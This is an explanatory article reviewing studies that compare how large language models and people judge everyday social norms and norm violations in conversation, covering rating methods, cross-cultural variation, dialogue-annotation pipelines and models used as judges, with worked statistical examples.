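# How Language Models Judge Social Norms in Conversation, Compared with People

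## What it means to judge a social norm, and how models are compared with people

A social norm is a shared expectation in a group about how people should behave in a given situation. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, judge behaviour by these norms whenever someone asks whether an email sounds rude or a joke went too far. Psychologists and computer scientists have compared those judgments with people's, mostly by showing both the same short descriptions of scenes. Models estimate the average American view of everyday behaviour more accurately than almost any individual American, but they are poor at representing how norms differ between societies, over time and among individuals.

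Whether an employee breaks a norm by greeting the company president by first name depends on much more than the words. According to Penn State's *Probing Question*, the management professor David Morand surveyed 74 part-time MBA students and found that people often avoid choosing a form of address by using no name at all. They do this more with superiors two or more levels up than with their own boss, and most of all with the chief executive. Some large American firms, including General Electric and UPS, had a policy of reserving title and surname for dealings with outsiders, so a first-name greeting that is fine in the corridor can be wrong in front of a client.

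Norms for addressing people also vary by country. Erin Meyer's *What Makes a Boss too Formal?* describes a manager who moved from Nigeria to Denmark and was surprised that everyone, from the secretary to the shop floor, used his first name. For *How to address your lecturer?* (2016), researchers asked students from different countries to imagine the same American seminar and choose among eight ways of addressing the lecturer, including "Maria" and "Professor Smith". Their choices still varied widely by country. Norms also change over time within a country. *A New Look at Address in American English* (2002) repeated a 1961 study and found that first names had become more common between people of different rank, or at least 15 years apart in age. A 65-year-old president and a 25-year-old employee may therefore have learned different rules. The judgment also depends on what the speaker knows.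 An employee who uses the president's first name seems insolent if he knows the president insists on "Dr.", but only clumsy if he is new and hasn't heard.

### Norms, violations and conventions

Most norms are unwritten and many are small. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) gives examples such as how close to stand to someone while talking and how loudly to talk. A norm violation is behaviour that departs from a norm that applies in the situation. For example, an employee at a firm with a first-name policy violates no norm by calling the president "Barkley", whatever the custom at other firms.

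A social norm is also more than a widely shared opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. Both of these beliefs about others can be wrong. In a 1972 study, every landlord interviewed would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would.

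Psychologists separate two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what people in a group do, or what others expect them to do. An injunctive norm is what people in the group think one should do. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, showed how much the two can differ. They left a handbill on the windscreen of every car in a hospital garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with it. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread, yet 41% of the visitors dropped the handbill when the researchers had littered the floor, against 11% when they had cleaned it. When a confederate first drew attention to the state of the floor by dropping a handbill in plain view, the gap grew to 54% against 6%. The two norms can also differ in conversation. In a team where everyone talks over everyone else, interrupting is the descriptive norm, but most of the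 team may still think it wrong.

Another distinction is between moral and conventional rules. The psychologist Elliot Turiel devised a test for it in the 1970s, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes. The experimenter tells a child about a transgression and asks whether it was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if the person in charge allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another school or country. Children typically answer that hitting someone would still be wrong in all these cases, but that calling a teacher by her first name, a standard example of breaking a convention, is fine if she allows it. Most children make this distinction by their fourth birthday. Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt argued that people in non-Western cultures treat a much wider range of acts as moral issues than Turiel's definition (harm, injustice,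 violated rights) allows.

Conventional rules are harder to test models on, because whether one has been broken depends on which group's convention applies. A test item that names no group may therefore have no definite right answer.

### Where the tests come from

The rating method goes back to Price and Bouffard, who in *Behavioral appropriateness and situational constraint as dimensions of social behavior* (1974) had 52 undergraduates rate how appropriate 15 behaviours were in each of 15 situations. Some behaviours were more acceptable than others overall, and some situations allowed more than others. But a substantial part of the variation depended on the particular combination of behaviour and situation, so adding a score for laughing to a score for funerals would not predict how people judge laughing at a funeral. Later studies used the same design on a larger scale. Strimling, Karlsson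 and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, with ratings from 555 Americans. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies, using 150 scenarios.

Computer scientists instead collected norms as written sentences. For Social Chemistry 101 (2020), Maxwell Forbes and colleagues had crowdworkers read short everyday situations and write rules of thumb about them, of the form "it is rude to...". Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was a language model trained on similar crowdworker judgments. A user typed in an act and got back a short verdict, with no mention of whose norms it was based on. Any current general-purpose model can do what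 Delphi did, but researchers still use the Social Chemistry material as a source of scenarios. Strimling and colleagues object to this approach because sorting acts into acceptable and unacceptable discards the degrees in between, and scoring a model against one fixed answer hides how much people vary.

### Three questions that look alike

Researchers ask models three kinds of question: how appropriate a behaviour is, what people in a particular group would say on average, and whether a line of dialogue breaks a given norm.

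Strimling and colleagues told the model to imagine a number of people from the United States rating a scenario from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and to estimate their mean rating to two decimals. A number on this scale is an appropriateness rating. Here the model predicts other people's ratings rather than giving its own.

Checking against a stated norm takes more steps because the relevant norm has to be chosen first. In *Cultural Compass*, Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) used one language model to find which norms in a collection apply to a user's request and a second to decide whether a chatbot's reply violates any of them. The measured violation rates ranged from 4% to 23%, depending on the chatbot and the kind of norm. They had not yet checked the judging models against human experts, so it is hard to tell how much these rates reflect the chatbots'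 behavior rather than the judging models' errors.

If a prompt asks how appropriate something is without naming a society, the model's answer still reflects a particular one. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models' ratings of 150 scenarios, given with no society named, with the same models' estimates for 90 named societies. In three models, the unlabelled ratings were closest to the estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. The unlabelled ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey responses.

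Naming the society removes much of that trouble. Eriksson and colleagues also compared "how appropriate is this in society X" with "what would people in X say on average" over 30 scenarios. Their main finding, that models make societies too similar, held under both wordings, so the choice between those two may matter less for a model than for a person. The landlords, for example, answered differently when asked what they would do themselves than when asked about everyone else.

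An act can also break a rule without being inappropriate. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) drew 450 scenarios from Social Chemistry 101, keeping only those whose rule of thumb condemned the act, so every scenario violated a written rule. New raters found 78% of the scenarios socially inappropriate and 73% morally wrong. A model that correctly reported a broken rule would therefore have disagreed with people in roughly a fifth of cases about whether anything inappropriate had happened. Conversely, a remark can respect the one norm the researcher asked about and be offensive for some other reason.

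### The measures, with small numbers

Suppose survey respondents use the 0 to 9 scale to rate calling the president by first name in three settings, and two models estimate the average ratings. The figures are invented.

| Setting | People's average | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board meeting | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Lift | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Office party | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimates and the values they are meant to match. Model A is off by 2 every time, so its error is 2. Model B is off by 1, 1 and 0, so its error is about 0.67. Correlation measures how closely the estimates rise and fall with people's, regardless of any constant offset. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means no linear relation. Model A scores 1 and Model B about 0.94. Which model is better depends on the use, since Model A matches the pattern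 exactly but is too lenient throughout, while Model B's estimates are closer to people's actual values on average.

The model with the higher correlation can also have the larger error. Strimling and colleagues report the squared correlation, which is the share of variation that a model's estimates account for. GPT-5 reached 0.91 and its predecessor GPT-4.5 reached 0.89, but GPT-4.5 had the smaller mean absolute error, 0.68 points against 0.81. Eriksson and colleagues calculate the correlation across societies separately for each scenario and call it cross-cultural accuracy. They also report compression, which is the spread of a model's estimates across societies divided by the spread in the survey.

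The model's error of 0.68 was smaller than that of any of the 555 human participants. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants gave their own ratings, in whole numbers, while the model estimated the average rating. A participant who knows that most people would say 4, but personally sees no harm and answers 7, is counted as 3 points wrong. With its estimates rounded to whole numbers, the model still beat 553 of the 555, but rounding doesn't remove the difference in task. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they believe the shared norm is, an argument that seems partly right.

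In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues got better evidence by giving 320 people the same task of estimating the averages. The six models they tested still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about an average. Pooling people's estimates improved accuracy a lot because their mistakes differed from person to person, but pooling the models' estimates helped little because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

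Yes-or-no verdicts on dialogue need other measures, such as precision and recall. Suppose 10 lines in a conversation of 100 break a norm, and a model flags 12 lines, 6 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 6 out of 12, or 50%. Its recall, the share of real violations it finds, is 6 out of 10, or 60%. Accuracy would be misleading here because the model gets 90 of the 100 lines right, the same number as a model that never flags anything.

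All of this assumes that someone knows which 10 lines are the violations. In practice human annotators decide, and they disagree, so a model's agreement with people is usually compared with how well people agree with each other. Suppose two annotators each flag 20 lines out of 100 and give the same verdict on 80 of the lines. Two people flagging lines at random at that rate would already agree on about 68. The annotators therefore achieve 12 of the 32 points of agreement possible above chance, or about 0.38, a figure known as Cohen's kappa. A model that reaches 0.38 with either annotator is doing as well as a second person would, even though a fifth of its verdicts would be counted as errors.

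Models and people have to be scored against the same standard. A majority verdict from five people is steadier than any one person's, so a model scored against the majority tends to look better than two individuals scored against each other, even if it is no better than they are. Rai and colleagues, whose raters agreed only moderately, compared models with both the consensus and individual raters.

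### The average verdict and the spread of verdicts

A model can judge as people do by matching their average rating or by matching the spread of their ratings. Suppose ten colleagues rate the first-name greeting, and five give it a 2 and five give it an 8. A model that always gives it a 5 has a mean absolute error of zero against the average, even though no colleague gave that rating. A model that matched the spread would give it a 2 about half the time and an 8 the other half, or would report that the office is split. Knowing about the split is more useful than knowing the average to an employee deciding what to say to the president.

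Much of the testing cannot detect this difference. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, point out that most benchmarks of common sense assume everybody shares one right answer. Strimling and colleagues queried each model five times per scenario and averaged the answers, so their results concern only the average. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people agreed less about scenarios set in the same country than about ones set in culturally close or distant countries, so a single label summarizes a nation's view poorly. They treat agreement with the majority's choice as just one part of how well a model matches people.

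When researchers have looked at the spread of answers, they have found that models' answers vary less than people's, a pattern called under-dispersion. Rai and colleagues asked people and six models how strongly those involved would feel various emotions after a norm violation. People's answers were spread fairly evenly over the scale, while every model's answers were significantly more clustered.

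How serious under-dispersion is depends on how the model is used. One person asked the same question ten times would not give answers as varied as those of ten people either, and Rai and colleagues deliberately gave the models no personas. Under-dispersion is forgivable in a model used as a single adviser, provided its answers indicate when opinion is divided. It is a much worse fault when a researcher uses the model in place of survey respondents, because their disagreement is part of what the survey was meant to measure.

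## Deciding whether a line of dialogue breaks a norm

The norms of a conversation are unstated, so judging whether a line breaks one takes several steps. Suppose a transcript contains the greeting "Morning, Barkley". A reader has to think of norms that might apply, such as a rule about addressing superiors, and check that they are relevant by asking whether this is a workplace and whether Barkley outranks the speaker. The reader then works out what obligations the people have to each other, and finally decides whether the speaker kept the norm or broke it. Even a reader who knows the firm's rules well will find nothing wrong with the greeting if they mistake Barkley for a junior colleague.

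In *LLM-Human Pipeline for Cultural Grounding of Conversations*, Pujari and Goldwasser (2025) ran models through the whole sequence on about 23,000 Chinese conversations and had native speakers check a sample of the results. The models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to how the best current models perform. The study is still useful because it measured the steps separately.

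### From conversation to verdict

The conversations came from three existing collections. Nearly 16,000 were from Chinese television and the rest from online forums and chats. Pujari and Goldwasser gave each one to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. They asked it for an English translation, a list of the people and their relationships, the Chinese cultural norms that applied, any violations and their effects, and a summary. The model produced about 110,000 descriptions of norms and violations.

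Many of the descriptions expressed the same norm in different words, so annotators who had grown up in mainland China worked with clustering software to sort them into 35 "norm concepts", which covered 64% of the descriptions. Each concept has a setting, a short description of a violation, and two roles. The actor is the person who should follow the norm, and the recipient is the person affected when the actor follows or breaks it. In the concept "Respect for Authority", the actors are subordinates, students or children, and the recipients are people with power over them. A violation is behaviour that intentionally contradicts what those in charge expect or decide.

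A model then received each conversation with one norm description and its concept. It had to report whether the description matched the concept, whether the norm was relevant to the conversation, who filled the two roles, and whether the actor had followed or broken the norm. If the actor had broken it, the model also named the violating action, the violator, the victim and their emotions.

Pujari and Goldwasser tried two ways of checking the results. In self-verification, a model reconsiders an earlier answer. In multi-agent verification, several copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, divide the work. One copy writes criteria for a good answer, another scores the answer on them, another tests whether the criteria are robust, and the last decides whether to keep the item.

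### Relevant norms, unreliable verdicts

Three native annotators judged 726 norm descriptions from 239 conversations. The table gives the share of items they considered correct.

| What the annotators judged | Before checking | After self-verification | After multi-agent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The norm description is relevant to the conversation | 81% | 82.2% | 88.4% |
| The description fits its norm concept | 91% | 93.4% | 94.8% |
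| The verdict (kept or broken) is right | 60.3% | 64.3% | 66.1% |

The models were good at finding norms but poor at applying them. A score of 60.3% is weak on a yes-or-no question, where a coin toss gets 50%. Vague norms can't fully explain the weak result, because the annotators mostly agreed on verdicts. Their agreement was 0.68 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. If half of the norms were broken, this means two annotators gave the same verdict on about 84% of the items, and on more if the split was less even. The model did much worse than another native speaker would have.

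The rise to 66.1% is also less than it seems, because the checking only discarded items and corrected no verdicts. Of every 100 verdicts, about 60 were right and 40 wrong. Pujari and Goldwasser report that 81.4% of the right ones, or about 49, survived the multi-agent check. If those 49 are 66.1% of what remained, about 74 verdicts remained, including 25 of the 40 wrong ones. The check therefore discarded about 11 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. By the same arithmetic, self-verification discarded about 16 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini did better on relevance, where it removed about half of the irrelevant descriptions and fewer than a tenth of the relevant ones.

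The annotations still had some value. When Pujari and Goldwasser added them to the input of a small Llama model, its F1 score for recognising emotions in one set of television dialogues rose from 24.7 to 29.8. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum here is 100. But the added text also described the setting and the speakers, so the verdicts may have contributed little to the gain.

### The mother who opposed her son's relationship

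One dialogue that Pujari and Goldwasser print shows how a verdict can fail to follow from the norms. Mrs Zuo complains that her son is giving something to a "foolish girl" in his class. Her husband thinks the gift is reasonable. When the son comes home, Mrs Zuo tells him that the classmate must have drugged him and seduced his soul, and her husband asks whether that is how a mother speaks. The son asks them both to stop, saying that he has his own opinions on the matter and they should trust him.

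GPT-3.5 listed three norms for this scene:

- Children should respect their parents and obey their opinions and decisions.
- Families should preserve unity and harmony.
- People should maintain good relationships and meet social obligations, such as giving gifts to classmates.

It then reported a single violation. By opposing the relationship, Mrs Zuo had gone against a norm of respecting children's autonomy and choices.

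That norm is not on the list, and it conflicts with the norm of obeying one's parents. Under the obedience norm, the most likely offender is the son, who tells his parents that he will decide for himself. Mrs Zuo could have broken either of the other norms, since her insults disturb the family's harmony and she objects to a gift, but GPT-3.5 gave neither reason. It also didn't name Mr Zuo as an offender, though he rebukes his wife in front of their son. The model made a similar mistake in its list of effects, which includes an effect of "disrespectful language" that it hadn't reported as a violation.

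The verdict may still be right. Many Chinese parents would agree that a mother should let her son choose his girlfriend, especially if he is 25 rather than 15, and the dialogue doesn't give his age. But a reader couldn't have predicted the verdict from the three norms alone, so the list doesn't help in checking it. One possible explanation is Western assumptions in the training data, a bias Pujari and Goldwasser warn of in general, but a single dialogue isn't enough to establish it. The annotators' verdicts may also be biased, since all three were graduate students and probably closer in age to the son than to the mother.

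In another printed example, the model assigned the wrong roles. A man asks a pregnant woman when her baby is due and urges her to go to the hospital early because transport in the area is poor. She teases him about being eager to become a father. The model had to test this conversation against the concept "Respect for family elders", in which a younger family member is the actor and an elder, such as a parent, uncle or grandparent, is the recipient. Nothing in the dialogue suggests that either speaker is the other's elder. The model still judged the norm relevant, on the ground that a birth involves respect for family roles, and entered "younger family member" and "elder family member" as the roles, apparently copying them from the concept. The checking step then passed the annotation as accurate and described the scene as a respectful interaction between younger and elder relatives.

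### The rubric the checking model wrote for itself

The criteria in the multi-agent check came from the model. It received a description of the task with one or two examples each of good and bad answers, and wrote its own rubric. For relevance it produced about twenty criteria, each on a five-point scale, including social hierarchy, age sensitivity and emotional tone. For the full annotation, with its roles and verdict, it wrote ten. Four of these cover factors that people plainly do consider:

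- how strongly the context, such as the setting and the relationships, influences the interpretation of the norm
- whether the norm is appropriate within the culture of the conversation
- how far differences between generations affect the norms
- whether the parties are fully aware, somewhat aware or unaware of the norm.

The other six include the emotional weight of the norm, the consequences of breaking it, and who bears the responsibility for following it.

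The list is sensible, but it is weak evidence about how the model judges. It gives the criteria no weights and often no direction. Under the rubric, a speaker being "not aware" of the norm could excuse him, count against the annotation, or make no difference. Several criteria describe the scene and have no bearing on the quality of the answer. A "significant difference" between generations, for example, is equally compatible with a right or wrong verdict. A separate copy of the model then decided whether to keep or discard each item, and Pujari and Goldwasser did not measure which scores influenced those decisions.

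A language model is also trained on a great deal of etiquette advice and sociology, so it can list the usual considerations whether or not they affect its verdicts. To find out whether they do, a researcher has to change one factor and keep everything else the same. Suppose people rate the greeting "Morning, Barkley" three points lower when the speaker knows that Barkley insists on "Dr.", and a model rates it only half a point lower. The model then gives the speaker's awareness too little weight, even if awareness is the first item in its rubric. Pujari and Goldwasser tested only whether the rubric as a whole improved the data, and the improvement was small for verdicts.

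### False alarms in earlier models

An earlier paper, *NORMSAGE* (Fung, Charkaborty and colleagues, 2022), also had a model propose norms and then check them. GPT-3, a predecessor of the ChatGPT models, extracted candidate norms from short stretches of dialogue, judged whether each was a correct social norm, and decided whether the conversation followed the norm, contradicted it or had nothing to do with it. On 100 examples divided evenly among those three answers, GPT-3 was right 68% of the time, and 80% when the question named the speaker.

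Naming the speaker helps because one person in a conversation may break a norm while another keeps it or points out the breach. In a scene from the British sitcom *Citizen Khan*, Mr Khan boasts about his importance while a property manager tries to tell him that a venue is already booked. Only Mr Khan's lines break the norm of listening to others. A 12-point gain from naming one person suggests that confusing the speakers' roles is a large source of error. Fung and colleagues also had reason to doubt self-checking. A model about one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3 was slightly better than GPT-3 at judging whether the norms GPT-3 had written were correct, and they suspected that GPT-3 tended to accept its own text.

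In *NORMDIAL*, Li, Subramanian and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the norm in advance, so it did not have to identify which norm applied. ChatGPT wrote dialogues in Chinese and English that each kept or broke one norm, then labelled every turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or not relevant. Two annotators corrected its labels for 200 dialogues in each language. Measured against the corrected labels, ChatGPT had found 99% of the violations in English and 86% in Chinese, but only about half of its violation labels were correct (51% in English and 54% in Chinese).

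Many of the false alarms were on turns that only set the scene, such as a polite request that an employee then rudely refuses. ChatGPT's prompt described the situation, and for these dialogues the description already pointed to a violation, which may have led ChatGPT to find the violation too early. The annotators also worked from ChatGPT's labels instead of starting from scratch, which would tend to make the model look better than it was.

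Zhan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RENOVI*, tested detecting a violation separately from correcting and explaining it. They collected 512 Chinese dialogues written by people and 8,746 written by ChatGPT, and concluded that GPT-3.5 was still far from good at detection. It did much better at explanation. They gave ChatGPT 100 lines that human annotators had marked as violations and asked it to rewrite each line and justify the change. Human judges thought ChatGPT had correctly explained what was wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 95% for explanations by people. But ChatGPT's instructions had already identified each line as a violation, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model would have noticed the problem unprompted, or that there was a problem at all.

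### Real and invented dialogues

All of these results depend on where the dialogues came from. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) explains why good test material is scarce. Real conversations are private and expensive to collect. Text scraped from video sites and forums rarely contains explicit violations, and television dialogue is exaggerated. Dialogues that models write to break a given norm are often contrived. The objection to television also applies to the earlier study by Pujari and Goldwasser, which took about 70% of its conversations from television.

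A dialogue can sound natural and still contain a much more obvious violation than people usually commit, so ratings of naturalness don't show whether the violations in synthetic dialogues are realistic. Annotators rated the naturalness of the Chinese dialogues that ChatGPT wrote for Li and colleagues at 3.78 out of 5, about the same as transcripts from television and online video (3.69) and well below 20 dialogues that native speakers wrote for the purpose (4.50). In English, the synthetic dialogues scored 4.41 and the purpose-written ones 4.15.

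Synthetic dialogues can also be harder to label. Zhan and colleagues had reviewers check the norm category, the violation and its seriousness. The reviewers disagreed on 97 of the 512 human-written dialogues (19%) and 186 of 500 synthetic ones (37%). ChatGPT supplied the original labels for the synthetic set, so some of the extra disagreement may come from its mistakes rather than from ambiguity in the dialogues.

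Wu and Goldwasser tried a different order, in which their model first invented two characters and a plausible conflict, then wrote the conversation, and then looked for broken norms. People judged 82% of the reported violations valid. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60.3% that Pujari and Goldwasser found, because it covers only the violations that the model reported, in conversations designed to escalate, and doesn't account for any it missed.

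Training on this material barely helped with dialogue from other sources. Wu and Goldwasser trained a small Llama model on their dialogues and tested it on the American sitcom *Friends*, where its detection rate rose from 16.33% to 17.52%, or about 13 more cases out of 1,096. Training on the dialogues of Li and colleagues lowered the rate to 15.10%. The *Friends* test is loose because a remark counted as a violation whenever it turned another character's mood from positive to negative. Bad news does that too, so the low scores don't mean the model missed five out of six real violations.

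### The violations GPT-4o missed

Unlike ChatGPT, which raised false alarms, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, missed most violations in *Strangers in a new culture see only what they know* (Weng, Alzughbi and colleagues, 2025). Weng and colleagues wrote eight short exchanges between people from different countries, four with a cross-cultural violation and four without. They varied the age, gender and nationality of both speakers to make 512 versions, and asked GPT-4o to answer in one word whether a violation had occurred. It flagged 92 of the 256 versions with a violation (35.94%) and only 1 of the 256 without. The paper reports a specificity of 98.92%, but that figure is the precision, 92 correct flags out of 93. The specificity, the share of versions without a violation that GPT-4o left unflagged, was 99.6%.

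Nearly all of the flags concerned power distance, which is how far people in a culture accept unequal power. GPT-4o found 67% of the power distance violations but under 5% of those that concerned uncertainty avoidance, a culture's preference for rules and stability over ambiguity.

Nobody compared these verdicts with people's. Weng and colleagues decided for themselves which exchanges contained a violation, and some of their decisions are debatable. In one exchange, a speaker from a culture with high uncertainty avoidance doesn't want to present an unfinished idea, and a colleague replies that the project is at an early stage and there is no need to worry so much. They count the reply as a violation, but many people would take it as reassurance. GPT-4o flagged it in 2 of 64 versions. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether the model or the label was wrong, and Weng and colleagues recommend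 adding human evaluation.

The effect of the speakers' stated identity is more informative because it depends less on the labels. GPT-4o flagged 47% of the violations between two men and 31% of those between a man and a woman, although the words were the same. It flagged 47% when both speakers were aged 40 to 59, and 25% when a younger person wrote to an older one. Weng and colleagues chose age and gender as details that should make no difference, which is hard to dispute for gender but less clear for age, since in many cultures seniority affects what one person may say to another. The percentages come from only four texts with violations, so different verdicts on one of them could produce much of the pattern.

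Weng and colleagues separately ran some of the exchanges 20 times without any personal details. GPT-4o flagged one of the power-distance exchanges in 19 of those 20 runs, but in only 38 of the 64 versions that included the details. This kind of test, which the self-written rubric lacked, shows that a model's verdict can change with facts that never appeared in its answers.

GPT-3.5 had made the opposite mistake in a pilot with 28 scenarios. It found 93% of the misunderstandings but was right about only 57% of the harmless exchanges. The direction of the error therefore varies with the model and perhaps with the prompt, so users can't correct for it by assuming models are always too strict or always too lenient.

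### Models as judges of other models

Researchers increasingly use a model's verdicts to score other models' dialogue, which makes it more important to check those verdicts. In *NormGenesis*, Hong, Choi and Kim (2025) compared GPT-4o's scores with people's. They had GPT-4.1 write 10,800 dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean in which the speakers kept a norm, broke it, or broke it and then repaired the damage, for example with an apology. GPT-4o scored the dialogues from 1 to 5 on six criteria, including how appropriate they were to the norm. Four Korean and two Chinese graduate students scored a sample, and the correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.928 for Korean and 0.945 for Chinese. Hong and colleagues report no human ratings for English.

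High correlations are easier to reach here than in ordinary conversation because the dialogues were made to be clearly good or clearly bad. The scores for appropriateness to the norm also show a disagreement about repaired violations that the high correlations don't reflect.

| Type of dialogue | Korean, people | Korean, GPT-4o | Chinese, people | Chinese, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm kept | 4.50 | 4.71 | 4.75 | 4.98 |
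| Norm broken, then repaired | 4.38 | 3.82 | 4.50 | 3.53 |
| Norm broken | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.22 |

People scored a dialogue with a successful apology almost as highly as one in which nobody had done anything wrong. GPT-4o marked it down by about one point in Korean and one and a half in Chinese. A developer who relied on GPT-4o as a judge would undervalue a chatbot that handles its own mistakes well. The gap needs confirming with more raters, though, because the human averages are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that each came from only a few ratings.

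*Cultural Compass* uses language models to look for two kinds of violation in a chatbot's reply. The reply may encourage the user to break a norm among people, for example by advising a guest in Egypt to finish all the food on the plate, when leaving a little shows appreciation. Or the chatbot itself may behave badly towards the user. Cheng and colleagues had not checked the models' judgments against people's. If the model that selects the relevant norms picks one that doesn't apply, the judging model can report a violation that never happened. This may happen less often than it did with GPT-3.5, because the norms come from an existing collection instead of being invented by the model.

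The missing check makes the results by country harder to interpret. All three chatbots had lower violation rates for Western countries such as the United States and Sweden than for China or South Korea. The chatbots may know Western norms better. But the same pattern could appear if the replies were equally good and the judge misunderstood Chinese and Korean norms.

Tests of whether models can infer a group chat's own unstated norms also rely on models as judges. *LoSoNA* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to decide whether a message complies. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) uses the smaller Gemini 3 Flash to label breaches and reports only spot checks of those labels.

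### Newer models on related tasks

Models from 2026 do better on some parts of the task. On Rai and colleagues' one-sentence scenes, the closed commercial models other than Claude rated wrongness about as people did, while the open models rated it higher than people did. These scenes didn't require models to find the line that broke a norm in a longer conversation.

*CompliBench* (2026) does involve such a search, though for a different kind of rule. Models had to find breaches of a dialogue system's guidelines, planted at known turns in long conversations. Even leading models were only modestly accurate. They penalised compliant turns and missed breaches, mostly because they misjudged when a guideline applied. This is the relevance step again, and the models struggled with it even though the rules were written down, which social norms usually aren't. Training seems to help. A small model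 with 8 billion parameters, trained on the same kind of data, matched or beat the leading models and also did well in subject areas it had not trained on.

*ScopeBench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on identifying whom a norm applies to, using 3,323 written norms rather than dialogues. Some apply to everyone, such as the ban on torture, and others to one culture, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice. Two people who independently sorted 100 of the norms into these groups agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. GPT-5.4 sorted 93.3% of the full set correctly, and six models from the Llama and Mistral families sorted at least 97% correctly.

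Liang and colleagues then showed the models statements that misstated whom a norm applies to, for instance by presenting one country's custom as a duty for everybody, and asked whether the statements were accurate. The six models that had sorted best accepted the error, or added another, in 40% to 42% of cases. GPT-5.5 both wrote the statements and graded the answers, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy, but the gap between the models' performance on the two tasks is too large to dismiss. A model that correctly identifies whom a norm applies to when asked directly may still get it wrong when a user assumes the wrong answer.

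## How the setting changes what is appropriate

A greeting that is fine in the corridor can be wrong in front of a client, so a model that judges conversation has to account for how the setting affects whether a behaviour is appropriate. Studies of dialogue test this poorly because each dialogue has only one setting. The American study by Strimling and colleagues provides the best evidence because it paired every behaviour with every setting.

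### 37 behaviours in 15 situations

The behaviours include arguing, cursing, flirting, laughing, mumbling, talking, playing cards and bringing a dog. The situations include a church, a job interview, a family dinner, a lift and one's own room. Strimling and colleagues recruited the 555 participants online in January 2023, aiming for a balance of gender, age, politics and education. Each participant rated ten behaviours in five situations.

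The scenarios are very short. "Argue at a family dinner," for example, leaves out the topic and who is at the table, so the study covers kinds of speech rather than specific remarks.

GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average ratings. Strimling and colleagues then repeated the test with three models released later in 2025. All four models' estimates were closer to the average ratings than nearly every participant's were, even when the estimates were rounded to whole numbers.

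| Model | Mean absolute error | Participants beaten | Participants beaten, whole-number answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

A model that knew only that fighting is usually bad and drinking water is usually fine would explain part of the variance without understanding settings, and Strimling and colleagues don't separate that part of the 89% from the rest. But if particular combinations of behaviour and situation account for more than 11% of the variance, which seems likely from the 1974 study that introduced the method, GPT-4.5 must have got some of them right.

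### Predicting the average and giving one's own view

The main objection to the comparison is that the models predicted the average rating while the participants gave their own views. This favours the models more when people disagree more. The averages had a median standard error of 0.32 points. Strimling and colleagues report about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 people rating 50 scenarios each would give 50. The standard deviation of ratings for a typical scenario was therefore about 2.0 points if there were 40 ratings, or 2.3 if there were 50. If ratings are normally distributed, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 (√(2/π)) times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 2, a person's own view would typically differ from the average by about 1.6 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's error.

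This is true even of a person who knows the average exactly. Suppose all 555 participants knew every norm perfectly and each gave their own view on 50 scenarios, with their disagreements scattered at random. Each person's error would be about 1.6, and even one error below 1.0 would be unusual. All four models would then score better than all 555 people without having any more information about the norms. In the real data, about 11 participants did better than Claude Sonnet 4, presumably because some people's views are consistently close to the average.

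The same arithmetic allows a fairer comparison, between a model and a small group of people. Averaging several people's ratings cancels out much of their disagreement, so the average of six or seven people from the same pool would come about as close as GPT-4.5 did. Matching Claude Sonnet 4 would take about four people. *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* points out that models have rarely been compared directly with a sample of human participants, which is what a researcher would otherwise use. By this estimate, GPT-4.5 can replace a small sample, which is useful but much less striking than beating 555 people individually.

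Strimling and colleagues scored the human participants individually, and an individual has no special access to the group's average. In *LLM knowledge of social norms*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) thinks the comparison unfairly favours humans, because what humans typically say defines the right answers. His objection would hold if the humans had competed as a group.

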